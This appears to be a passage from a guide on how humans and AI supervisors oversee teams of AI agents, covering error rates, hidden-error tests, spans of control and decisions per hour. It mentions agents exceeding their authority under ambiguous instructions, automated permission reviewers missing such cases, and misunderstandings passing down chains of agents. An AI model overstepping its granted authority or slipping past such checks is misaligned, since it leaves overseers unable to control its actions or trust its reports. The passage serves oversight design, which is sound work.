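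| Arrangement | Requests | Requests the human handles | Serious errors | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human checks everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 4 |
| AI supervisor, same agents | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 5.6 |
| AI supervisor, five times as many agents | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 28 |

If the number of agents stays the same, the human has a fifth of the work and slightly more errors get through. With five times as many agents, the human is as busy as before and the number of errors that get through rises from four to 28. Part of that increase comes from doing five times as much work, but the organisation still has to deal with all 28 errors. The result would be worse if the AI supervisor ran on the same model as the agents and misread the same instructions.

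According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users of current systems often have to choose between giving repeated approvals and relying on an automated reviewer whose decisions they can't follow. The paper also cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

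Longer chains of command can also spread misunderstandings. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that today's models tend to carry out any instruction that doesn't break a firm rule. If the AI supervisor slightly misunderstands the human, each agent below may pass the misunderstanding on without questioning it. The paper calls for agents to query instructions that are allowed but unclear, which would catch more misunderstandings but give the human more questions to answer.

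The human can check the AI supervisor by reading a random sample of the requests it settled alone. The organisation should also plant its hidden errors in the agents' work before the AI supervisor reviews it. Errors planted only among the cases it forwards would test the human but not the AI supervisor. For the most serious actions, Foster recommends a small, trusted program outside the model that blocks any forbidden action an agent proposes. Nobody needs to monitor a spending limit enforced this way until an agent reaches it.

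Supervisors may also get worse at their job over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on automation and argue that long use of AI systems erodes the skills needed to oversee them. They recommend rotating supervisors and keeping up their practical skills. This is a position paper, and much of the evidence comes from people using AI rather than directing teams of agents. Still, a supervisor who sees only one request in five gets less practice, so it makes sense to leave them some routine cases and to repeat the hidden-error test every few months.

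The human is still responsible for whatever the AI supervisor lets through, because the human decided which requests the supervisor could settle alone and how many of those to check, and these choices determine which mistakes go unnoticed.

### Common mistakes

Copying the military number is a mistake because the same span can be far too high for some agents and far too low for others. If the supervisor in the example had eight agents, as many subordinates as the leader of a nine-man squad, waits would average about 11 minutes in calm conditions and 15 in the emergency. But eight agents that each work for four hours at a time and then need two minutes of attention would take up less than 7 per cent of the supervisor's day.

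A span should also be based on how many decisions the supervisor has to make, rather than on the number of agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A reviewer could therefore handle about a third more work from the second system.

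A limit on decisions per hour also stays useful longer than a limit on agents as models improve. The four agents in the calm example request about six decisions an hour. If a better model doubled their neglect time to 60 minutes, the supervisor could have six agents with the same three-minute limit on waits, and they would request about five decisions an hour.

Finally, organisations tend to measure in calm conditions because those are the most common. Such measurements miss both the faster pace of an emergency and the simultaneous requests for help when a service that all the agents use breaks down. The waiting-line model doesn't account for these simultaneous requests either, because it treats each agent's troubles as separate. With four agents and five-minute interactions, the last agent waits 15 minutes, compared with an average of 2.7 minutes on an ordinary day. If one answer fixes the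 problem for all four, nobody waits long, but the supervisor has to realise that the requests have the same cause. Organisations can test whether the supervisor does by switching off a shared service in a test copy of the system.
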